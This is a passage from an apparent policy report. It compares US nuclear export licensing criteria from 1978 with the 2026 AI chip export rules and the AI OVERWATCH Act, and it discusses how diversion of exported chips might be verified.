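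The Congressional Research Service concluded that the suppliers' decision had left nuclear trade with India almost entirely to individual governments. By March 2012 the French company AREVA had delivered 300 tonnes of uranium, and Russia was building two reactors at Kudankulam. Section 128 had been one obstacle to American sales, but in June 2012 American companies had still not begun nuclear trade with India, largely because a 2010 Indian law could make reactor suppliers liable for accidents.

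### Argentina, Brazil and South Africa

Argentina, Brazil and South Africa also had nuclear activities outside safeguards when the criterion took effect. All three later accepted full-scope safeguards, which is the most promising evidence that Section 128 worked.

The criterion did not cut any of them off from foreign reactors. In 1979 Argentina ordered its third reactor from a German company. It used heavy water and natural uranium, which Argentina had in abundance, so it did not depend on American enrichment. GAO reported the Commerce Department's view that Argentina had chosen this type partly to avoid problems obtaining enriched fuel. In 1983 the Argentine government disclosed that it had secretly built an enrichment plant.

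In 1975, three years before Section 128 became law, Brazil turned to West Germany for reactors and for enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States had announced in 1974 that new enrichment contracts would depend on its spare capacity, and it severely restricted exports of enrichment technology. According to GAO, doubts about American supply and the wish for an independent nuclear industry were decisive in Brazil's choice. South Africa bought two reactors from France in 1976. General Electric had originally won the contract but withdrew when its partnership with a European company broke up.

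French officials warned at the time that denying technology could push countries to develop their own. Argentina's enrichment plant fits that warning, although the Argentine government may have wanted the plant anyway.

South Africa, Argentina and Brazil changed their policies more than a decade after the criterion took effect. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, after dismantling the six nuclear weapons it had built. In December 1991 Argentina and Brazil signed the safeguards agreement that took effect in 1994.

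### The suppliers' rule of 1992

In April 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, meeting in Warsaw, agreed to require full-scope safeguards for new nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. Congress had adopted essentially the same criterion in Section 128 fourteen years earlier. The new rule did not cover existing contracts, and Russia relied on a 1988 agreement with India to justify supplying the reactors at Kudankulam.

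The 1978 Act directed the President to seek common export policies among suppliers. When GAO reviewed the results in 1981, other countries had not fully adopted any of these policies. West Germany, France and others had nuclear industries to support, and many foreign officials resented what they saw as American conditions imposed without consultation.

Several later events made agreement easier. West Germany, the main supplier to Argentina and Brazil, announced in 1990 that it would require full-scope safeguards for new contracts. In 1991 inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons program, which embarrassed governments whose companies had sold it equipment. By then the rule seriously affected fewer countries, so suppliers had less trade to lose. American law probably helped by keeping the proposal alive and giving American diplomats a reason to press for it, since American companies already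 had to follow the rule. But the law alone is unlikely to have persuaded the other suppliers, because they had resisted the rule for more than a decade.

### What the law caused

The suppliers adopted their rule in April 1992, after South Africa had joined the treaty and Argentina and Brazil had signed their agreement. The rule therefore cannot have caused those decisions, though the three governments may have anticipated it. Germany's announcement came early enough to influence Argentina and Brazil.

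All three countries had other reasons to change policy. Civilian governments had replaced military rule in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and the two neighbors had begun to visit each other's nuclear plants. Both were also short of money. In South Africa, Cuban troops were leaving neighboring Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government was preparing to give up white minority rule. Any of these changes could have led to the same decision without an American export criterion. Restricted supply may have made it harder to keep refusing, but it had done so for years without changing policy.

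India's case suggests that Section 128 had a weak direct effect. Carter had hoped that Prime Minister Morarji Desai's government would accept full-scope safeguards in connection with fuel for Tarapur. In *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”*, a study of American concessions to India between 1978 and 1980, the historian Sarkar (2019) judged that Carter's visit to India achieved little of substance. GAO found that Indian officials regarded the demand as a violation of sovereignty and as discriminatory, because it applied only to non-nuclear-weapon states. India was also nearly able to produce nuclear power without foreign help. Pakistan would not accept full-scope safeguards until India did.

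Spain may be a better test, because it had bought many American reactors and had more to lose. By 1981 it had moved toward placing all its nuclear activities under safeguards. But Spain also hoped to join the European Economic Community and Euratom, which gave it another strong reason to accept them.

GAO also counted twelve countries, including Egypt, Turkey and Indonesia, that had ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since the 1978 Act. It did not attribute these ratifications or Pakistan's pursuit of a bomb to the Act, and it found the influence of American policy difficult to assess in both cases.

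Statistical methods also have difficulty isolating the law's effect, because the criterion applied to every non-nuclear-weapon state from the same date, leaving no comparable group of unaffected buyers. Only a few countries were refusing to comply. Of the six best known, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa eventually complied, while India, Pakistan and Israel did not. Comparing six countries cannot separate the effect of one American law from the effects of changes of government, regional wars and the end of the Cold War.

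Counting only the holdouts may also understate the effect. A government that wanted American reactors might have decided in the 1980s not to build an uninspected plant, and that decision would have left little evidence. The criterion was most likely to work on such governments because they had not yet invested money and prestige in a plant they would have to open to inspectors. This is plausible, but establishing it would require records of actual decisions.

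Congress had also intended to offer rewards. The 1978 Act called for an international fuel authority whose benefits would go to non-nuclear-weapon states only if they accepted full-scope safeguards and built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants of their own. It also asked for proposals for an interim fuel stockpile that could produce up to 100,000 megawatt-years of electricity, equal to a year's output from a hundred large reactors. GAO found in 1981 that the fuel assurances had either failed to materialize or offered other countries little incentive. The record therefore shows how the restriction worked without most of the rewards Congress had intended.

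### The claim of lost sales

American manufacturers complained that the 1978 Act drove customers to foreign competitors. Their best example was the vessel for Argentina's new reactor. Combustion Engineering, an American company, was apparently a leading candidate to make it, but Argentina could not meet the Act's criteria without full-scope safeguards. While the two governments discussed a solution, a German firm won the contract. Industry officials said the contract was worth $60 million and 200 jobs for three years.

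Buyers' behavior further supported the manufacturers' case. South Korea ordered four reactors from Westinghouse after the Act but insisted on the right to cancel if export licenses came late. In 1980 Taiwan, which had bought all six of its reactors from American companies, asked for international bids for the first time. It required each bidder's government to commit to issuing the licenses and to guarantee enrichment services for forty years. Some foreign customers also cited the Act when they ended enrichment contracts with the United States. The State Department acknowledged that American companies had to forgo some sales because buyers would not accept the required safeguards.

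The market figures give the claim less support. The table adds up the yearly figures that GAO published for reactor exports to non-communist countries.

| Period | American exports (megawatts) | All exports (megawatts) | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1973 | 21,442 | 24,943 | 86% |
| 1974–1977 | 15,455 | 34,398 | 45% |
| 1978–1980 | 3,780 | 9,775 | 39% |

Most of the fall in the American share came before Congress passed the Act. If American companies had kept their 45 percent share after 1978, they would have sold about 4,400 megawatts instead of 3,780, a difference of less than one large reactor. The shrinking market reduced their sales far more, as total exports fell from about 8,600 megawatts a year to 3,300.

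This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. One more American order of 1,000 megawatts would have raised the share for 1978–1980 to 49 percent, higher than before the Act. The comparison also leaves out the effect of American policies that predated the Act and later became part of it. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) found "little evidence" that the Act had caused lost sales, but concluded that the earlier policies had contributed to losses in Brazil and Iran. Iran had objected to an American veto over sending its spent fuel for reprocessing.

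Other lost orders had commercial explanations. Spanish utilities chose German reactors in 1975 and 1977 because the financing was better. Argentina and Romania ordered heavy water reactors, which American companies did not make. The Commerce Department replied that every additional difficulty makes a sale less likely, even if nobody can identify which one lost the sale. That is reasonable, but it does not show how large the effect was.

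Section 128 can account for only part of any lost sales. Most of the complaints GAO collected were about licensing delays, American control over reprocessing, and fear that Congress would change the rules again. Section 128's full-scope safeguards criterion affected only the few buyers that had not accepted such safeguards, and the Argentine vessel is the clearest example of a sale lost because of it.

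The Commerce Department predicted that the harm to U.S. exporters would continue unless other suppliers adopted the same principles. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule removed much of this disadvantage, because a buyer could no longer avoid full-scope safeguards by choosing a French or German company. But China did not join the group until 2004, and before then it built a power reactor for Pakistan.

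## Criteria for AI chip licenses in current rules and bills

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of AI chips, the data center processors used to train and run AI models. Congress has given BIS much less instruction on chips than it gave the NRC on reactors. The AI OVERWATCH Act would change that, and in December 2026 congressional leaders were preparing to attach a version of it to the annual defense bill.

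### How BIS decides

BIS works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act sets broad aims, such as restricting exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm American security, but it does not list conditions that a chip buyer must meet. BIS writes those conditions itself and can change them in a final rule without first asking for public comment. The Act also exempts BIS's decisions from the general statute on judicial review of federal agencies.

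One provision of the Act does resemble a fixed statutory criterion. It requires BIS to consider how an export would affect the American defense industrial base and to deny the license if the effect would be significantly negative. This test protects American supply and does not concern what the foreign buyer does with the goods.

BIS publishes a review policy for each kind of item and destination. Under a presumption of denial, BIS expects to refuse the application unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application with no presumption. BIS can approve an export despite a presumption of denial, and it can refuse one that meets every published condition. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy also review applications and can appeal a disagreement to higher committees and finally to the President.

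### Policy on China since 2025

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which the Trump administration announced in May that it would abandon. In April 2025, the government halted exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit earlier limits on sales there. Three months later, it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

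On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that China could also buy Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. An H200 has more than six times the processing performance of an H20 by BIS's measure.

The administration also considered a new worldwide system. In early March 2026, Reuters reported on a draft that might require the largest foreign buyers to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft later that month. Congress had not voted on any of these changes.

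### The January 2026 rule

BIS put the December announcement into effect on January 15, 2026, with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). It moved H200-class chips for users in China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The first figure combines the chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic:

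total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. Its memory bandwidth is about 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it qualifies on both measures. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is well above the first limit. The B200, for instance, scores about 36,000.

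The applicant must also provide nine certifications:

1. The applicant reports how many of the chips have gone to American customers for use in the United States, along with the chip's specifications and any changes to them since its launch.
2. The export will not delay any existing or new American order for the applicant's advanced chips, or divert factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users.
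3. Exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of American sales.
4. The chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and no prohibited party will take part in the sale or have remote access to the chips.
5. The buyer has described how it screens customers to keep out prohibited remote users.
6. BIS has a list of the intended remote users who are in, or belong to companies from, China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
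7. A buyer that rents out computing power will not pass on model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) to undisclosed users without permission, or give prohibited parties access to anything trained on the chips.
8. The applicant has described the buyer's physical security.
9. An independent laboratory in the United States will test every shipment before it leaves.

The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It may test a sample from each batch. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason.

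These certifications are not license criteria in the sense of Section 127, because they don't determine whether BIS approves a sale. An applicant who provides all nine gets case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, but BIS may approve or refuse the sale under either standard. BIS commits to checking the certifications routinely, by "any methods it deems appropriate".

The rule covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A presumption of denial still applies to shipments from other countries and to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, such as a Chinese firm's data center in Malaysia. Since factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, an exporter has to bring them to the United States for testing before sending them to China. That route also lets the government collect Trump's fee as an import tariff, though the rule does not mention the fee.

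### How the 50 percent cap works

BIS describes the cap in two ways. The introduction to the rule counts shipments of the product, while the binding text counts total processing performance. For a single model with fixed specifications, the two give the same answer:

maximum exports to China and Macau = 0.5 × all US sales of that model since its launch

If American customers have bought 600,000 H200s, exporters may send up to 300,000 to China. The limit can only rise, because it is based on total American sales since the chip's launch. China could therefore receive large numbers of an older chip after most American buyers have moved on to a better one.

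The cap also discourages companies from designing chips specifically for China. A chip model with no U.S. sales has an allowance of zero, so it cannot qualify for case-by-case review, no matter how low its performance is.

Another difficulty is how to count other exporters' unused licenses. The cap refers to chips "exported", so an applicant might reasonably leave out chips that BIS has approved but that have not yet shipped. If several applicants did this, BIS could approve more exports than the cap allows and would have to stop some of them later.

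### Approvals and deliveries

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS's license records for China. They show approvals for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million. If all the approved chips were one model, the cap would require American sales of at least 1.76 million:

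879,868 ÷ 0.5 = 1,759,736

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD. The Defense Department added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses. Being on the list does not automatically disqualify a buyer under the January rule, which relies on BIS's own definitions and lists.

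The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). BIS appears to have approved some licenses while the presumption of denial still applied, though these may have been for less powerful chips. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Such pressure can affect any licensing agency, but it matters more when the agency has no fixed conditions to cite.

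Few of the chips have reached China. The records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", and Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). One reason was that China's government requires import licenses and decides on them case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first H200s under that system reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. If that means other countries, the arrangement is hard to reconcile with the American rule, which still presumes denial for Chinese companies' facilities abroad.

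### The AI OVERWATCH Act as introduced

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), S. 4456, would add conditions for chip exports to the Export Control Reform Act. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill on April 30, 2026, with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren. The conditions would apply to sales to any company that is based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or has a parent company there, wherever the chips are sent. The Secretary of State could add certain other countries to the list.

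The bill divides data center chips into two groups. BIS would have to deny every license for the strongest, called "restricted" chips. A chip is restricted if it scores 21,000 or more. A chip that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, is also restricted if it scores 4,800 or more, or somewhat less if its performance is high for its area. An H200 is not restricted, because it went on sale earlier and scores below 21,000.

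The fixed date would broaden the ban over time. As manufacturers retire older models, there would be fewer chips as powerful as the H200 that anyone could lawfully sell to China. BIS could revise the technical limits, but only starting two years after it sent Congress a required strategy. It would also need a majority vote of the committee of export control agencies, and the change could not harm national security.

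The remaining "covered" chips would need individual licenses, since the bill bans general ones. At least 30 days before approving a license, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application, the proposed license and four certifications:

1. The export has "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, directly or indirectly.
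2. The license will not adversely affect the American defense industrial base, including the supply of these chips and their main components to Americans.
3. The license will not adversely affect the American lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power.
4. The license will not adversely affect national security.

BIS would have to attach the analysis behind each certification and a technical assessment of the effect on American leadership in AI. The wait would be 60 days for submissions between July 10 and September 7, when Congress is often away.

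These are fixed statutory criteria, because BIS could not issue a license without certifying that each one was met. The first requires, among other things, that the US government has "no information" that the buyer supports such activities. An official can check that against government files but could not prove that a company will never help its country's army. If a country's laws require companies to assist its security services, BIS would also have to explain how the license conditions deal with that threat. The second criterion tightens the test in current law, under which BIS must deny a license only if the harm to the industrial base would be *significant*.

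The bill would end every existing license for covered chips on the day it became law. BIS would then have to deny each new application within one business day, until two weeks after Congress received a strategy for winning the AI race. The Commerce Department would lead work on the strategy, and the bill sets no deadline for it. An administration that opposed chip sales could therefore keep the ban in place by never finishing the strategy, though one that favored them would have reason to finish quickly.

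The bill would loosen controls in one respect, by letting American companies that BIS designated as trusted send chips to their own data centers in most countries without a license. These companies would have to keep most of their computing power in the United States, meet security standards and undergo annual audits or attestations. Owners from countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of a trusted company.

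### The House bill

Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the House version, H.R. 6875, in December 2025. The bill would treat chip licenses much like major arms sales. Congress would have 30 days to review a proposed license and could block it by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval.

Unlike the House bill, S. 4456 as introduced does not provide for a joint resolution to block a license. Congressional committees could hold hearings and publicize their objections, but Congress would have to pass an ordinary law to stop one. The House bill's joint resolution avoids the constitutional defect of the 1978 Act's concurrent resolutions, but the President could veto it. The House bill's main advantage would be a recognized procedure for objecting. Neither bill would give Congress much power over a President determined to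 approve a sale.

### One sale under the rule and the bill

Suppose an American exporter wants to sell 20,000 H200s to Haiyun, an imaginary private cloud company in Shanghai with no known military customers. American buyers have received 600,000 H200s since launch, and exporters have already shipped 285,000 to China.

Under the January rule, the chip qualifies, but the order is too large:

(285,000 + 20,000) ÷ 600,000 = 50.8 percent

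The exporter can cut the order to 15,000 chips or wait until American sales reach 610,000. It chooses the smaller order.

The supply certification is harder. Chip factories can usually switch a production line from one customer's design to another's, so almost any newly made H200 uses capacity that could have gone to an American buyer. The rule does not specify whether the exporter may therefore sell only chips already in stock, which is the stricter reading, or need only show that no American customer was actually waiting.

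Haiyun must also explain how it screens its customers. Nearly all of them are in China, so its list of remote users would include most of its customers. Once a laboratory has agreed to test the chips and the paperwork is complete, BIS and the other departments can approve or refuse the sale.

Suppose the Senate bill became law on January 1, 2027, in the form in which it was introduced. Any license Haiyun already had would end that day. A new application in February would fail within one business day. If Congress received the strategy on April 1, BIS could consider applications from April 15. If BIS sent the committees the license and certifications on May 3, it could approve the sale on June 2 at the earliest. If BIS instead sent them on July 15, the longer summer wait would run until September 13.

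BIS might well be able to make the first certification, since the government has no adverse information about Haiyun. The third is a problem for any sale. If the United States had 100 units of computing power and China had 20, the American lead would be five to one. Selling China one more unit would reduce it to about 4.8 to one. Read literally, the third certification forbids every export, because every chip sent to China narrows the lead. If "adversely" means a noticeable effect, BIS could easily certify 15,000 chips, and then the next 15,000, until the total was large. A limit on total sales would avoid both results, as the January rule's cap does for a single model.

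The buyer's identity would matter more under the bill. If the customer were Tencent instead of Haiyun, the Under Secretary would have to certify that the government had no information linking Tencent to Chinese military capabilities. That would be very hard to certify honestly, because the Defense Department has Tencent on a list of alleged military companies. Under BIS's current discretion, Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips.

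### Comparison with Section 127

The table sets the rule and the Senate bill as introduced beside the nuclear criteria and the Section 126 procedure.

| | January 2026 rule | AI OVERWATCH Act (S. 4456) | Section 127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the conditions | BIS | Congress | Congress |
| Who finds them met | BIS | The head of BIS, with the State, Defense and Energy Departments | The NRC, after a favorable executive branch judgment |
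| Evidence | The exporter's data, the buyer's descriptions and laboratory tests | Enforceable mechanisms, the government's own information and written analyses | Foreign governments' assurances and other information available to the US government |
| If a condition is not met | Presumption of denial | No license | No license, unless the President orders the export |
| If all are met | BIS may approve or refuse | BIS may approve or refuse | The NRC must approve if the other legal requirements are met |
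| Who can waive them | BIS can approve anyway or change the rule | Nobody | The President |
| Review by Congress | None | At least 30 days' notice of every license | 60 days of continuous session if the President overrides the NRC |

The bill is stricter than Section 127 because it has no waiver, but it has a weaker check on the official who applies the criteria. The Under Secretary who approves the licenses would also make the certifications, with no separate finding like the NRC's. If The Information's account is right, Kessler was pressing for approvals and, under the bill, would also have been the one to certify that they did no harm.

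Congress would see the analysis behind each certification, so a careless one would be embarrassing. But a willing official could interpret phrases such as "adversely impact" loosely, and the lack of a waiver would make that more tempting. In the dispute over Japan's reprocessing plant, the Energy Department avoided a nuclear criterion by interpreting a definition narrowly. An administration that wanted a chip sale and had no lawful exception could do something similar.

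The flat ban on restricted chips leaves much less room for interpretation, because it depends on a chip's performance, which an engineer can measure, and the date it went on sale, which can be checked in sales records.

### Arguments over the bill

Supporters include both parties' leaders on the Senate Banking Committee. At a hearing on December 3, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, described reports of American chips reaching Chinese-owned companies and of Chinese developers remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records Warren's charge that the government had let Nvidia put profits ahead of national security. Three conservative groups, including American Compass, argued in a letter to House leaders that China was exploiting gaps in the controls. They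 called it "dangerous and shortsighted" to let adversaries buy the chips they need to challenge American dominance, Semafor reported.

Supporters of putting conditions into law have a good argument based on the record since 2025. The administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them in July and opened the H200 trade in December. It can change course again, and neither Congress nor the companies can plan around that. The approvals for companies on the Pentagon's list also show that BIS's conditions allow buyers whom many members of Congress would exclude.

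Smuggling is weaker support for license criteria, because smugglers do not apply for licenses. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at the hearing that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had followed the export rules (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). A separate bill, the Chip Security Act, addresses smuggling by requiring ways to track where chips go. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

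The main case for allowing sales is that they fund research and give Chinese developers who build on American chips less reason to improve Chinese ones. When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the January rule, Kessler said in the bureau's press release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged lawmakers to keep chip controls out of the defense bill. He argued that this would protect American technology without harming the chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

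Much of the disagreement is about whether access to American chips would slow China's effort to make its own. The Senate bill would require the Commerce Department to answer that question in its strategy, although licensing would already have stopped by then. Evidence from 2026 counts against the chipmakers' claim that access would slow the effort. China's government held back H200 imports after Washington allowed them, and James reports that domestic chips were taking over the Chinese market. A government that turns away foreign chips to protect its own industry is unlikely to give up that industry because more foreign chips become available.

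By the same evidence, a ban would achieve less, because China was mostly not importing the chips it would block. It would also cost Nvidia less than the number of approved licenses suggests. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under its licenses and told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its latest quarter. The bill could cover some of those sales too, because it includes weaker data center chips if they have enough memory bandwidth.

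### The defense bill of December 2026

Supporters chose to attach the bills to the National Defense Authorization Act because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, Senate leaders planned to add the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which restricts sales of chipmaking equipment, to a package of amendments, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). China's government denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House passed its own defense bill that month by 216 to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

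The White House still opposed the chip measures in August. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a related measure by Banks from the previous defense bill. Scott endorsed the current measures on December 3. Politico called this "a significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, his was the last approval the negotiators needed.

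As of December 4, the negotiators had not released the final text. Faisal describes a version that differs from S. 4456 in at least two ways. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, whereas the original ban has no end date. It would also address Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers, which the original license requirement does not cover because renting time on a chip does not export it. For other advanced chips, Congress would have 30 days to block a license. This provision sounds closer to the House bill than to the Senate's simple notice, though a news summary could describe either that way.

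Faisal does not mention the four certifications or the end of existing licenses, so negotiators may have kept, weakened or dropped them. The certifications matter most for H200-class chips, because BIS could not license a sale unless it certified, among other things, that the buyer would not help China's military. If the certifications were dropped, BIS would keep its present discretion over those chips and would only have to give Congress time to object.

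## Applying the nuclear criteria to AI chips

In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Khawam (2026) traces the review procedure in the AI OVERWATCH Act to the Arms Export Control Act, which has given Congress time to object to major weapons sales since 1976. The chip bills of 2026 do not take their conditions from the Atomic Energy Act.

Researchers have borrowed more from nuclear practice. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closest to the nuclear criteria. It proposes an AI counterpart to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would follow a new international agency's safeguards and track their most advanced chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes licenses that identify each chip, its recipient and any planned transfers, backed by tamper-evident cameras like those nuclear inspectors use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute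 Governance* (2025) draws instead on the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which member countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods.

No published proposal appears to adapt Sections 127 and 128 themselves for AI chips. The chip criteria below are therefore this report's analysis of how each nuclear condition might carry over, and nobody has introduced them as a bill.

### Safeguards on exported chips

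A chip version of criterion 1 would require that someone be able to confirm that the chips are where the license says they should be for as long as they work. In some ways this is easier than accounting for plutonium, because chips do not dissolve or turn into something else, and each advanced chip holds its own cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity. But no international agency inspects data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume diversion can be detected but do not provide a way to detect it.

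In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compared ten export verification methods that could be ready in about a year. They rated three as highly effective: on-site inspections, random return requests and measurements of signal delay, all of which check location. The ratings are their judgment and do not come from tests.

In an on-site inspection, officials compare the serial numbers of a sample of chips with the exporter's records. BIS could do this now, but its records show what companies have shipped, which may differ from what a site holds today. The only buyers that must keep inventory logs and report twice a year are operators in its Data Center Validated End User program, which approves certain foreign data centers in advance.

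A small sample is enough to expose a large diversion:

chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − (share still present)^(number checked)

Suppose a data center should hold 10,000 chips but 1,000 are missing. Inspectors who check for 30 of the 10,000 at random have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 are missing, their chance falls to 26 percent, and they would need to check for about 300 chips to reach 95 percent.

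The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognize a missing chip. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme included non-working replicas for inspectors to count. IAEA inspectors have similarly long had to watch for dummy fuel assemblies. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment runs.

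Under a random return request, BIS would name particular chips and give the owner a day or two to ship them to a nearby US embassy or trade office. A chip that had left the country would probably not arrive in time. The burden on honest owners looks small because data centers already replace faulty chips. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. BIS would first need a registry of who owns which chip, and embassies would need trained staff and secure storage.

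The cheapest method uses the time a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so:

maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometers away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 13 milliseconds to answer. An inspector can narrow the position further by using several servers, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes.

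A fast response to a delay check is good evidence that a chip is near the server, provided that nobody has tampered with the server or copied the chip's key. A slow response is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because network traffic or the owner can also cause the delay. A chip in a warehouse or shipping container does not respond at all. Delay checks are therefore most useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

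Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, which is trivial for a chipmaker. Engineers have built a basic prototype for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version, reportedly for Blackwell chips first. According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could do the tracking in the Chip Security Act, but had never put this in writing.

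Nvidia would run the servers in its own system, so it would be checking its own customers. Nuclear law gives that role to the IAEA, not to reactor manufacturers. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by running some of the servers or hiring auditors, but it has no system for accrediting auditors yet. It is also short of money. The administration requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald expect would still leave a funding gap.

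The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require some way of verifying whether exported chips have been diverted. The department could choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections. In a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects that owners can prepare for inspections unless they come at random or at very short notice. The objection is sound, because a data center that was in order one week a year could meet, on paper, a criterion that required only periodic visits.

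### A banned use

Criterion 2 narrowly bans nuclear explosive devices, which are easy to distinguish from power stations. Chips have no single forbidden product, but a law could ban their use to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to work for a foreign military intelligence service. BIS already applies a similar rule to services. Americans may need a license to help train an AI model for a company based in a country under a US arms embargo if they know that the model will support such purposes.

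It is difficult to find out how a buyer will use AI chips. Exporters can check whether the buyer's stated use fits its line of business, and would question, for example, a small biology laboratory that ordered thousands of chips. Avellar and Grunewald rated this check's effectiveness as low because a front company can claim a suitable business.

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, know more. They can work out how much each customer has used:

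operations = peak operations per second × share of peak in use × seconds × number of chips

A customer that ran 1,000 H200s for 30 days at 40 percent of their peak speed would have performed about 2 × 10²⁴ eight-bit operations. The figure would be the same whether the customer was training a translation tool or a system for choosing military targets. It might be low in the most dangerous cases, since some work on weapons of mass destruction may not need unusually large amounts of computing.

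Inspectors can in principle detect that a government has taken plutonium for a bomb, because some plutonium will be missing. Counting chips would not reveal a banned computation, because the chips stay in place afterward. A chip license could require a promise about how the chips will be used, and a proven breach could end further sales, but the official deciding whether a breach had occurred would depend almost entirely on the buyer's word and on American intelligence. The nuclear ban on weapons *research* has the same weakness.

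### Data center security

Criterion 3 exists mainly because a thief could make a bomb from a few kilograms of stolen plutonium. A few stolen chips would add almost nothing to a country's computing power. The more valuable target in a data center is an advanced AI model, which a thief can copy without removing anything. A chip version of the criterion would therefore have to cover computer security and staff access as well as fences and guards.

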